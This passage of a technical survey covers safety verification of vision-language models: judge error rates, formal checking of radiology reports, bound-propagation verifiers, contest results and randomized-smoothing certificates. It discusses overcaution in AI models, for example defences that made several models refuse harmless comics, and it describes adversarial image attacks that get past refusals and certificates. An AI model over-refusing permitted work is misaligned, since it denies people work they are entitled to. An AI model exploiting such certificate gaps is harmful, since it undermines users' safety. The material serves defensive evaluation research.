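No judge in the table has equal error rates, but some still give a safe lower bound. GPT-4o in the first row flagged about 22% of answers when only 4.5% were harmful, which made the models look much less safe than they were. Llama Guard 3, a model built for safety judgements, flagged under 2% and made them look safer. In the Japanese test, Gemini 3 Flash flagged roughly 6% of answers, while people found about 11% harmful. Giving GPT-4o a human-written reference answer helped it catch more harmful answers, but it also marked down safe answers for being short, such as a plain "no".

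The error rates also change with the requests, so rates measured on one set can't be assumed to hold for another. Tan and colleagues found that, on harmless requests about sensitive topics, people labelled 45 of 1,435 answers harmful, while the judges flagged 352. At the error rates in the table, only about 26 of those 352 were actually harmful.

Many studies report only how often the judge agrees with people, which doesn't show whether the judge tends to miss harmful answers or flag safe ones. In *Reading Scene States* (2026), the judge agreed with the human majority on 46 of 50 answers (92%). People counted 40 answers (80%) as successful attacks and the judge counted 36 (72%), so all four disagreements were harmful answers that the judge had passed. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) reports agreement of 80% to 92% on three benchmarks, and *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) reports 89.6% agreement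 on whether an answer was harmful, using a majority vote of five judges. Those figures alone don't show whether q is too high or too low.

People also disagree. *MUSE* (2026) measured agreement on whether a model had fully complied with a harmful request, using a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.61 between the judge and the human labels, and 0.56 between two people. For borderline answers, the "true" share p partly depends on who labels them.

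### Allowing for a known error rate

If people label a sample of answers, one can estimate both of the judge's error rates and allow for them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit α. A judge that catches a share T of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share F of harmless ones would flag this share of answers from a model exactly at the limit:

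α′ = F + (T − F)α

The model passes if the judge flags fewer than that by a margin large enough to cover the chance error in the judge's sample and the uncertainty about T and F.

Suppose people label 500 answers and find 10 harmful. The judge catches 5 of those 10 and wrongly flags 15 of the other 490. It then labels 10,000 more answers. For a limit of 5%, α′ is 5.4%, and at 95% confidence the formula requires the judge to flag less than 3.6% of them. A judge with these error rates will flag about 4%, so the model fails. The model would have passed a standard test on the 500 human labels alone, which allows up to 3.4% of answers to be harmful, because people found only 2%. The judge's 10,000 labels don't help because ten harmful answers are too few to estimate what share the judge misses.

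This agrees with a theorem by Feng and colleagues that a judge improves on the human labels only if it is accurate enough. Their guarantee of a 5% chance of passing an unsafe model is also approximate. The error shrinks as the samples grow, but they warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, as they usually are in safety. They tested the method on text, not images. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two kinds of data to estimate the failure rate itself.

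### Checking a report against its own findings

Some outputs can be checked for logical consistency. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) does this for chest X-ray reports, which have a Findings section describing what is visible and an Impression section giving the diagnoses. The property to verify is that the diagnoses follow from the findings.

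A language model first translates the findings into a list of true-or-false statements, and anything the report doesn't mention counts as false. A set of medical rules, which GPT-5.2 drafted and clinicians corrected, links findings to diagnoses. For example, a blunted costophrenic angle (the corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs) implies a pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. The solver Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then receives:

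findings and rules and not (pleural effusion)

The check tests whether a report's findings could all be true while a diagnosis is false. If they couldn't, the findings imply the diagnosis. A report that states a diagnosis its findings don't imply has gone beyond them. The same check also identifies diagnoses that the findings imply but the report omits. Like a VNN-LIB query, it searches for a violation, and each search takes milliseconds.

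Singh and colleagues tested seven models on five collections of X-rays. Soundness, the share of stated diagnoses that the findings supported, ranged from 95.6% to 99.4%. Only Qwen3-VL-8B exceeded their target of 99%, but it often left out diagnoses that its own findings implied. These figures are hard to interpret because soundness, as the paper defines it, is the same as precision, yet the same table lists precision separately and far lower, at 53% for a model with 96% soundness. The difference may arise because reports without any diagnosis count as fully sound.

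The check's effect on correct diagnosis is clearer. On two collections with diagnostic labels, deleting every unsupported diagnosis raised precision for all seven models, by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points. It also lowered recall, the share of actual diagnoses that the report states, by 1.0 to 9.2 points.

If software always deletes unsupported diagnoses, the remaining ones follow from the translated findings for every possible image, and proving this doesn't require analysing the network. The guarantee depends on the rules and the translation. Experts checked 100 translations and found no errors. If the sample was random, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

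However, the solver never receives the scan, so it checks only whether a report's conclusions follow from its stated findings. If an X-ray shows fluid around the lung but the model writes that the costophrenic angles are sharp and there is no effusion, the report is consistent and passes. If the model reports a blunted angle that isn't there and diagnoses an effusion on a healthy scan, that report also passes, as would a consistent report on a different patient. The most dangerous errors may be in the findings themselves, and Singh and colleagues state openly that the radiologist must confirm them.

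### The model that always refuses

A model that answers every request with "I can't help with that" never gives harmful instructions. It trivially satisfies the chat model's specification for every image and text, but it is useless. A specification therefore needs a second condition that requires the model to answer harmless requests.

The second condition needs its own input region, which can't include every image because a picture can make a harmless text harmful. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) shows this by pairing a fixed text, "Describe the image", with pictures that contain written requests. One picture might contain a request for bomb-making instructions and another a request for a cake recipe, so the model has to read the picture to respond properly to both.

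Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, show how misleading one condition can be without the other. They sent 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests to 17 open models, some of them with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in all. They then attached a plain white image to the same requests. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, two numbers describe its behaviour:

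separation = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, with 50% at zero. Separation measures how well refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a lower threshold means the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

With the blank image, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 90.1% to 96.8%, so it was safer by the one-sided condition. But its refusal rate for harmless requests also rose, from 40.0% to 74.1%, and its separation fell from 1.53 to 1.19, so it had become worse at telling the two apart. In one version of LLaVA-1.5, the blank image lowered the refusal rate from 61.8% to 29.3% for harmful requests and from 20.9% to 4.8% for harmless ones. The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 settings, towards more refusals in ten and fewer in seven. In all 14 settings where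 refusals clearly changed for both kinds of request, both rose or both fell.

Defences can have the same side effect. Tan and colleagues tested two defences on their comics. Both substantially reduced harmful answers for most models, but they also raised refusals of harmless comics by more than 80 percentage points for five models. Some smaller models produced an apology in response to a comic containing a question about how to introduce oneself.

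Even two conditions miss answers that are neither refusals nor useful. Röttger and colleagues call an answer "safe by accident" if the model gives no harmful advice only because it has misunderstood the question. They found this in 28.5% of the open models' answers and suspect that more capable versions of those models would give more harmful ones. Noe and colleagues use a five-point scale on which 1 and 2 are unsafe, 3 is safe but useless, and 4 and 5 are safe and informative. In Japanese, LLM-jp-4-VL gave unsafe answers to only 7.5% of requests, but just 5% of its answers scored 4 or 5.

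The two studies also differ on refusals. Röttger and colleagues count every refusal as safe, while Noe and colleagues often count a refusal as a mild violation if it does nothing to discourage a dangerous act. If a user sends a picture of bleach and writes "I am going to drink this", a bare "I can't help with that" is safe by the first standard but could be unsafe by the second.

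## Proving a property by bounding the network's outputs

The driving assistant needs no judge, because its answer depends on two scores. To prove that it answers "yes" for every image in a region, a verifier has to show that the lead of "yes" over "no", the first score minus the second, stays above zero throughout the region. The verifier can't try every image, so it computes a lower bound on the lead. If that bound is positive, the property holds.

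### Interval bounds

The simplest method passes a range of values through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant b, and applies a ReLU, which turns negative results into zero. If each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the sum is smallest when inputs with positive weights are as low as possible and inputs with negative weights are as high as possible:

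lowest sum = b + Σ wᵢlᵢ (over positive weights) + Σ wᵢuᵢ (over negative weights)

Swapping l and u gives the highest sum, and the ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero. This takes only a few times as much work as running the network once, and the resulting range contains every value the unit can take.

The range is often much too wide. Suppose two pixels each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and two identical units both compute their sum. Each sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The next layer subtracts one unit from the other, so the difference is exactly 0 for every image. Interval bounds instead give a range from 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 to 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, because the method keeps only the two units' ranges and ignores that both depend on the same pixels. If the assistant's lead were this difference plus 0.1, the property would be true, but the verifier would get a lower bound of −0.3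 and have to report "unknown".

Such errors also accumulate. If each layer merely doubled the excess width, 24 layers would multiply it by about 17 million.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation describes each unit with a formula in the pixel values instead of with a range. In the example, both units have the formula x₁ + x₂, so subtracting one from the other gives exactly 0.

The ReLU complicates this because its graph has a bend at zero. Let z be its input, between l and u, and h its output. If l is at least 0, then h = z, and if u is at most 0, then h = 0. If the range includes both signs, no single straight line describes the unit, so the verifier encloses it between two:

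αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Starting from the lead, the verifier replaces each unit with whichever line gives a safe lower bound and works back through the layers until only pixel values remain:

lead ≥ c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …

For an L∞ ball of radius ε around a photograph with pixel values pᵢ, the right-hand side is smallest when every pixel moves by ε in its harmful direction:

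lead ≥ c + Σ aᵢpᵢ − ε Σ |aᵢ|

Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so a tool can adjust them to make the bound as high as possible.

Linear bounds can still be too loose to prove a property that holds. Suppose two identical units both compute the ReLU of z = x₁ − x₂, with the pixels again between 0.4 and 0.6, so that z lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The lead is the first unit minus the second plus 0.05, so it is always 0.05. Interval bounds give a minimum of −0.15. With linear bounds, the first unit is at least αz and the second is at most 0.5z + 0.1. The best slope, α = 0.5, gives a minimum of −0.05, which is closer to the true value but still negative, so it doesn't prove that the lead is positive.

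### Branch and bound

When the bound is too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases. In this example, if x₁ − x₂ is positive or zero, both units equal x₁ − x₂. If it is negative, both equal 0. The units are exactly linear in each case, so the bound is 0.05 in both. The two cases cover every image in the region, which completes the proof.

In a real network, the procedure repeats:

1. Compute a lower bound on the lead.
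2. If the bound is positive, this case is proved.
3. Otherwise, choose a unit whose input could have either sign, and create one case for each sign.
4. Bound each new case in the same way.

The search ends when the verifier has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. If the network is made of weighted sums and ReLUs, then with enough time the verifier will either prove the property or find a counterexample, because once every sign is fixed the network is linear and an exact solver can settle the case. But 50 undecided units could require 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. Good tools avoid most of these by choosing which units to split and discarding whole groups of cases at once. If the input has only a few numbers, it can be easier to split their ranges instead.

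The contest results show how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that Ladner and colleagues describe, searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds, without splitting. On networks that sort photographs into 100 classes, it proved none of 200 properties. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 127 of them with branch and bound. (The designers had removed the properties that basic linear bounds could prove, so the comparison covers only the harder ones.)

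### What a vision-language model adds

Attention, the operation that lets each part of the input draw on the others, is harder to bound than a ReLU. It multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, uses an exponential function to turn the products into weights, and multiplies those weights by other quantities that depend on the image. Suppose two factors each lie between −1 and 1. When both are 0, their product is 0, but the best linear lower bound there is −1. Splitting the range of one factor in half halves this gap. However, no number of splits makes the product exactly linear while both factors still vary, whereas one split is enough for a ReLU.

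The model is also much deeper. The CLIP encoder in LLaVA has 24 layers and cuts a 224 by 224 image into 256 patches, so each attention head compares 65,536 pairs of patches in every layer. The language model that takes its output adds at least 32 layers.

Longer answers are also harder to verify, because each generated token becomes part of the next input. If the bounds on two tokens' scores overlap, they don't determine which one the model will choose, so the verifier has to follow both. With two candidates at each of 50 steps, there are again about a million billion possible answers. For the chat model, the verifier must also pass all of these through a judge, which is usually another large language model. The driving assistant avoids both problems because its answer takes one pass through the network.

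### Results from the verification contest

α,β-CROWN won the contest in 2026, as it had in 2025. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost, and α,β-CROWN had a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using mostly Claude Opus 4.8, came second with no wrong answers in the main track.

The benchmark closest to a vision-language model uses two small vision transformers, the type of network in LLaVA's image encoder. They have 2 and 3 layers and about 70,000 parameters each, and they take 32 by 32 pixel images cut into 4 or 16 patches. The designers replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the image, with batch normalisation, which only multiplies and adds constants after training. The networks classify about 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly. Each property allows an L∞ change of up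 to 1/255, and a tool has 100 seconds to prove or disprove it.

Another benchmark uses VGG-16, an older image classifier with 138 million parameters. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on these and three other image benchmarks. The results come from the 2026 report and, for the year before, from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

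| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved, 2026 | Refuted, 2026 | Unsettled, 2026 | Settled, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 125 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 of 18 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 | 129 of 200 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 | 175 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 | 43 of 45 |

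α,β-CROWN refuted one VGG-16 property in 2025 and none in 2026, so the instances evidently differ between years, and small changes in the results mean little. Other tools settled fewer properties on both main benchmarks, with one exception. On VGG-16, Vibecheck settled 16 in 2026, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT settled 15 each. On the transformers, Vibecheck proved 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63.

The exception is ACT, which reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties in about a second each, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN left open. This may be a real advance, but the contest results can't confirm it. The contest accepts a claimed proof unless a tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200 properties, so a program that always printed "holds" would also have received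 full marks. The designers warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools. On the photographs with 100 classes, ACT proved only 35 properties, and the contest marked ten of its answers on other benchmarks as wrong.

### Why the largest network was easier

Parameter count is a poor guide to how difficult a network is to verify. VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, had a perfect score, while more than a third of the properties remained unsettled for the networks with about 70,000 parameters. About three-quarters of VGG-16's parameters are in a single layer's weighted sums, which linear bounds represent exactly.

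The properties also differ in how much of the image can change. Those for VGG-16 range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 values. A single pixel can affect at most 576 of the 3.2 million units in the network's first layer, and the others keep a constant value that needs no bounding. In the formula for linear bounds, if the numbers |aᵢ| average 0.01, a change of 1/255 to every value lowers the bound by about 5.9, while letting one pixel take any colour lowers it by at most 0.03.

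The tools also proved the VGG-16 properties that cover the whole image. But the benchmark's description gives no radius, and nearly any property of this kind is easy to prove if the radius is small enough. Most of α,β-CROWN's proofs for this network took under half a minute, but three took about 18 minutes each. None of these results suggests that a tool could prove a property with a radius of 8/255 for a full-sized photograph.

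The number of inputs can matter more than the size of the network. One benchmark joins an image generator, which has five inputs, to a second network. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 properties, although its largest network has 68 million parameters.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

A proof in exact arithmetic leaves out the rounding that computers do after nearly every operation. This rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 from itself first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors add the terms of a long sum in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different scores for the same image on different processors.

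Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another, so they scored the 2025 contest twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting violations within 0.000001. On the photographs with 100 classes, the tool NNV came first when there was no tolerance, with 190 proofs out of 200, while α,β-CROWN got credit for 29 counterexamples. These add up to 219, so at least 19 properties counted as both proved and refuted. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as errors and it came last. Rounding may not explain all 19 errors, since NNV also has a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

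Under the 2026 rule described in the first section, a violation that depends on the tolerance no longer counts against a claimed proof. To decide borderline cases consistently, the organisers run every counterexample on a CPU with fixed versions of the same software. Ladner and colleagues concede that the resulting verdicts are reproducible but still depend on the implementation.

For a proof to cover the deployed model, the proved lead must be larger than any change that rounding can cause. If the exact lead is always at least 0.05, and rounding can change it by at most 0.001, the program that runs is safe too. A proved lead of 0.000001 would be too small. The verifier's own calculations also round, so a bound that it computes as slightly positive may be negative. It can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts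 for rounding when it runs on a CPU. Companies often compress a model's parameters to 8 or 4 bits before deploying it. This can change the scores far more than ordinary rounding, so the compressed model needs its own proof.

Verifiers can also have bugs. One benchmark contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, and eight of NeuralSAT's 35 answers on that benchmark were marked as wrong in the 2026 contest. The organisers' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

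### Can these methods scale?

None of the image benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a model that also takes or generates text. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that this gap is permanent, calling verification from a network's internals "fundamentally incompatible" with modern language models. Besides the objections about secret parameters and scale from the first section, they argue that the bounds become far too loose and that new architectures appear too quickly for anyone to build a verifier for each. They also regard the usual properties, such as robustness in a small ball, as toy specifications.

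Secret parameters prevent outsiders from proving properties of a network, but the developer has the parameters. New architectures also need less special work than the objection implies. The library behind α,β-CROWN accepts general networks, including transformers, and only a new type of operation needs new bounds.

The objection about scale and loose bounds has much better support. The best tool with a credible score left 77 of 200 properties unsettled for transformers with a few layers and tiny images. More computing power would help, since the limit was 100 seconds on one GPU. But splitting an undecided unit can double the work, so a thousand times more power may allow only ten more splits. This is evidence of a very large gap, but it doesn't rule out a better method.

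Even a perfect verifier couldn't prove a false property. The attack by Nie and colleagues changed commercial models' descriptions of nearly half of the photographs at 8/255, so no method could certify those photographs without changing the models.

One reply is to train networks that are easier to verify. During training, the program computes interval bounds for each image and adjusts the weights to improve the worst case that they allow. This makes the network more robust and its bounds tighter. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with a method that combines these bounds with attacked images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof for the whole ball. These are three of the six:

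| Images and radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 10 classes, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 10 classes, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

This approach lowers accuracy, since ordinary networks classify over 95% of these images correctly. The wider network has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but if every unsettled property turned out to be true, it would reach 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower one. The wider network may therefore be more robust, and its lower certified accuracy may be due to the verifier's limitations. To use this approach on a vision-language model, a developer would have to retrain the model and probably accept a large loss of ability.

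Another approach is to verify only a small component. One contest benchmark, safeNLP, does this for text. A large, unverified model converts sentences into embeddings, and a network with one hidden layer of 128 units sorts them into two classes, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The input region for each sentence is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of several rewordings. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 properties. The benchmark's designers suggest using such networks as filters in front of larger models. A similar filter could take the embedding of an image as input.

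However, the tools refuted 662 of those 1,080 properties, even though the designers had trained the networks to resist attacks inside the boxes. Some of the counterexamples may be vectors that no sentence produces. Conversely, a proof may not cover a new rewording, because its embedding can fall outside the box. Verifying the filter is easy because the proof leaves out the encoder, but an attacker who controls the pixels can change an image so that the encoder maps it outside the verified region.

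Deterministic methods can handle a large language model if the input is fixed. Chaudhary and colleagues use one such tool, Beaver, to check individual text prompts. With a fixed prompt, there is no region of inputs to bound, and the model gives the probability of every possible next token. A program can therefore follow the most likely answers and add up their probabilities. If it finds safe answers with a total probability of 90% and unsafe ones with 4%, the chance of an unsafe answer is between 4% and 10%, because the remaining 6% could be safe or unsafe. The same calculation would work for a vision-language model with one picture and one question, but the result would not cover a picture that differs by even a single pixel.

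## Certifying a model by adding random noise to the image

Deterministic verifiers must bound every layer of a network, so they don't scale to large models. Randomized smoothing needs no access to the layers. It runs the model on many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the picture can change before the most common answer can change. The proof works for a network of any size or design, but it covers only the most common answer, not the network's answer to the picture without noise.

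### A vote over noisy copies

Let f be a model that sorts images into classes, such as the "yes" and "no" of the driving assistant. To make a noisy copy of a picture x, a program adds a separate random number to each of the 150,528 values. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed model g returns the class that f is most likely to return for such copies:

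g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + noise) = c )

The noise is strong. If σ is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the noise moves about a third of the values by more than half the full range. A noisy copy is at an L2 distance of about σ√150,528, or 194, from the original. Cohen and colleagues suggest that large random changes "drown out" the much smaller change an attacker makes.

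### Why a small change cannot move the vote far

Suppose "yes" wins a share p of the votes at x, and an attacker then adds a change δ of L2 length r. The noisy copies of the altered image have the same distribution as before, shifted by δ. Since nobody knows which noisy images lead f to answer "yes", the proof uses the worst case, which is the model that loses the most "yes" votes under this shift among all models with a share p at x.

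For any noisy image t, divide its probability density in the shifted cloud by its density in the original cloud:

ratio = exp( δ·(t − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²) )

The ratio depends only on how far t lies from x in the direction of δ. "Yes" loses the most votes if the model gives that answer on the images with the lowest ratios, which are those furthest in the direction opposite to δ. The worst possible model therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and it answers "no" on the side δ points toward and "yes" on the other side.

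Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. For "yes" to have a share p at x, the boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond x. The attacker moves the centre of the cloud r closer to it, so the share of "yes" is still at least:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

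This is more than one half whenever r is below the certified radius:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. A change of 0.4 could reduce the share of "yes" from 90% to 68% at worst, so "yes" would still be the majority answer. Raising p to 0.99 increases the radius to 1.16.

The theorem holds whether f is deterministic or random, so it covers a text generator that samples its tokens. R cannot be made larger without more information about f, because Cohen and colleagues prove that for any change longer than R, some model with the same share p would give a different result.

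### The price of a large radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They first use a small sample, such as 100 noisy copies, to guess the winning class. They then draw a larger, separate sample and calculate a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α. If the driving assistant answers "yes" for 9,900 of 10,000 copies, the lower bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.987, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is about 1.11.

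The number of samples also limits the radius when every copy gets the same answer. If the true share were p, then n samples would all agree with probability pⁿ. Shares for which this is below α can be ruled out, which leaves p ≥ α^(1/n) and a largest possible radius of:

R = σ Φ⁻¹( α^(1/n) )

The table gives this limit for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The last column shows the largest L∞ ball that fits inside the certified L2 ball for a 224 by 224 image.

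| Samples, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Certified L2 radius | L∞ ball inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 | 0.49/255 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 | 0.81/255 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 | 1.05/255 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 | 1.25/255 |

Even with 1,000 unanimous samples, the certificate doesn't cover every image whose values differ from the original by one 8-bit step (1/255). The attacks on image descriptions and refusals in an earlier section used budgets of 8/255 to 64/255. A change of 16/255 to every value has an L2 length of 24.3, about 15 times the radius certified with 10,000 samples.

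More computing power can't close that gap. Certifying a radius of 12.2, which corresponds to 8/255, with σ = 0.5 would take more than 10¹³⁰ samples. With 10,000 samples, σ would have to be about 3.8, so typical noise would be nearly four times the range from black to white. A model could still give the same answer consistently under that noise, but only by ignoring the image.

Stronger noise reduces accuracy long before that point. Cohen and colleagues trained image classifiers on noisy copies of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each radius, they report the noise level that certified the most photographs:

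| L2 radius | σ | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certifying each photograph with 100,000 noisy samples took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Larger images tolerate more noise because more pixels show each object, so the certified radius can grow with resolution. Higher resolution also helps an attacker with a fixed L∞ budget (a limit on the change to each pixel), because the L2 length of the change grows with the number of pixels.

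### Refusals under noise

Seferis and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA 1.6, a later version of the open text generator from the first section. They kept each harmful request fixed and added noise with σ = 0.5 to the image. The requests came from the attack study by Qi and colleagues and included one for instructions on robbing a bank and one for a tweet claiming that COVID-19 is a hoax. Gemma 2, a language model with nine billion parameters, labelled each answer harmful or harmless. The error probability was 0.001, and the largest runs used 10,000 samples.

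Seferis and colleagues plotted four randomly chosen requests. One could not be certified as harmless because LLaVA gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy images. More samples would not help, since the certificate requires a majority of harmless answers. A handful of samples is usually enough to detect such a case and skip the full calculation.

On average over all the requests, 100 samples gave about half the radius that 10,000 samples gave, and roughly 60% of the radius from 1,000. Seferis and colleagues had predicted the loss with a formula. Compared with an unlimited number of samples, n samples should give about this fraction of the radius:

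1 − 1.64 z/√n

Here z is 3.29 for an error probability of 0.001. The formula gives 46% of the possible radius for 100 samples and 95% for 10,000, so the smaller run should reach 49% of the larger one's radius, close to the measured result. But unanimous votes could also explain that result, since they would give radii of 0.75 and 1.60, a ratio of 47%. By the formula, samples beyond 10,000 would add little to the radius, whereas with unanimous votes it would keep growing slowly.

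Using 100 times fewer samples halves the radius, so Seferis and colleagues are generous in describing the loss from using 100 to 1,000 times fewer as minimal. Certified accuracy, which here means the share of requests certified at a given radius, falls less. It was around 15% lower with 80 to 100 samples than with 10,000.

The noisy copies don't depend on each other, so a computer can save time by processing them in parallel. On four A100 graphics processors, up to about 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, hardly longer than a single picture. Processing 100 copies took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took 38 seconds. A commercial service would probably save less time, because it already fills its processors with other users' requests.

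LLaVA had no special training on noisy pictures. Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025) write in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* that smoothing requires a model that stays accurate under noise, which in practice takes adaptation. Their method helps medical models read noisy scans by tuning their prompts or adding a small number of trainable weights. Refusing a harmful request is easier than the driving assistant's task of seeing the barrier, because the request stays legible in the text and a model can refuse it without making out the picture.

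### The original model can still fail

After proving that their bound allows for some judge errors, Seferis and colleagues write that the radius is also a "lower-bound of the robustness radius for the original VLM". Taken literally, this is false, because the theorem guarantees nothing about the original model's answer to any particular picture.

For a 224 by 224 image and σ = 0.5, almost every noisy copy lies at a distance between 192 and 196 from the original image, so the votes don't directly test the model on closer images. Suppose a model gave a harmful answer to every image within 190 of a photograph and a harmless answer to every other image. All 10,000 votes would be "harmless", and the program would correctly certify the smoothed model to a radius of 1.60, even though the original model would give a harmful answer to the photograph and to every other image within that radius.

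No real model is this simple, but attackers do look for small regions of failure that random noise almost never hits. Cohen and colleagues say that the guarantee may not hold for the original classifier. Seferis and colleagues may have used "original" to contrast with the judge's labels. If so, the radius is valid for the true harmfulness of the smoothed model's answers, provided that the assumptions about the judge's errors examined in an earlier section hold.

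### What a developer would have to deploy

The certificate applies only if the developer deploys the vote. This is straightforward for the driving assistant because the winning answer is usable. The program can use far fewer noisy copies for everyday answers than for certification. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues made each prediction from 100 copies in 0.15 seconds. The program abstains if the vote is too close. At σ = 0.25, this happened for 12% of photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

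An attacker can exploit the model's option to abstain. Near the edge of the certified ball, the correct class may have only slightly more than half the votes, so the model often has to abstain if it takes only a small sample. The vehicle could treat an abstention as "yes", which is safe when there is a barrier but lets an attacker cause needless stops.

The chat model is harder to certify this way because a vote between "harmful" and "harmless" produces only a verdict, not text. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that this version of the smoothed model returns a different kind of result from the original. If the verdict is "harmless", the system still has to send the user an answer, and the certificate's value depends on which answer it sends.

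The system could send the user the original model's answer to the uploaded picture. But that answer was not counted in the vote and may be the harmful one the attacker wanted. The user could then receive instructions for robbing a bank even though the certificate was still true.

The system could instead send the answer to one noisy copy, drawn at random. At the edge of the certified ball, though, the theorem only ensures that more than half of such answers are harmless. To keep the share at 99% or more, r has to satisfy:

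Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33

With 10,000 unanimous samples and σ = 0.5, this reduces the radius from 1.60 to 0.44. With 1,000 samples the radius is only 0.07, and with 100 there is none.

The system could also send only an answer that it generated from a noisy copy of the picture and that the judge has labelled harmless. The judge's check then provides the safety for every possible picture, without a certificate. The certificate shows only that harmless answers will be in the majority within the radius, so there will usually be one to send. For an ordinary request, such as reading a street sign, the user would get an answer based on a noisy picture.

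Changing the classes would solve part of the problem. Suppose the judge sorts answers into "refuses" and "complies", and the system sends a fixed refusal whenever "refuses" wins. A certificate for a harmful request would then show that the deployed system refuses for every picture within R, apart from sampling error. When "complies" wins, the original model can answer using the unaltered picture, so answers to harmless requests keep their quality, although those answers are not certified.

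Grouping answers by meaning would make the smoothed model a closer replacement for the original, because the vote would return a text answer. In their experiments, however, Seferis and colleagues grouped answers only as harmful or harmless.

All of these designs give local certificates, so a malicious user can upload an image from outside the certified balls. The system can still take a vote on that image, and the vote may well block the attack, but no certificate issued in advance guarantees that it will.

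### Smoothing the image features

Running the whole model repeatedly is wasteful when the noise affects only the image. *Provable Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models via Feature Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, January 2026) proposes smoothing only the image encoder. Feature-space Smoothing encodes several noisy copies of the image and averages the resulting vectors. The language model receives the average and runs once, so the system returns an ordinary written answer.

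Let e(x) be the encoder's output for a picture, scaled to length 1, and let ê(x) be the average over all possible noise. The method measures how well the encoder withstands noise with a score between 0 and 1:

S = ½ ( 1 + average of cos( e(x + noise), e(x) ) )

For every picture x′ within an L2 distance r of x, Xia and colleagues prove that:

cos( ê(x′), e(x) ) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ ) − 1

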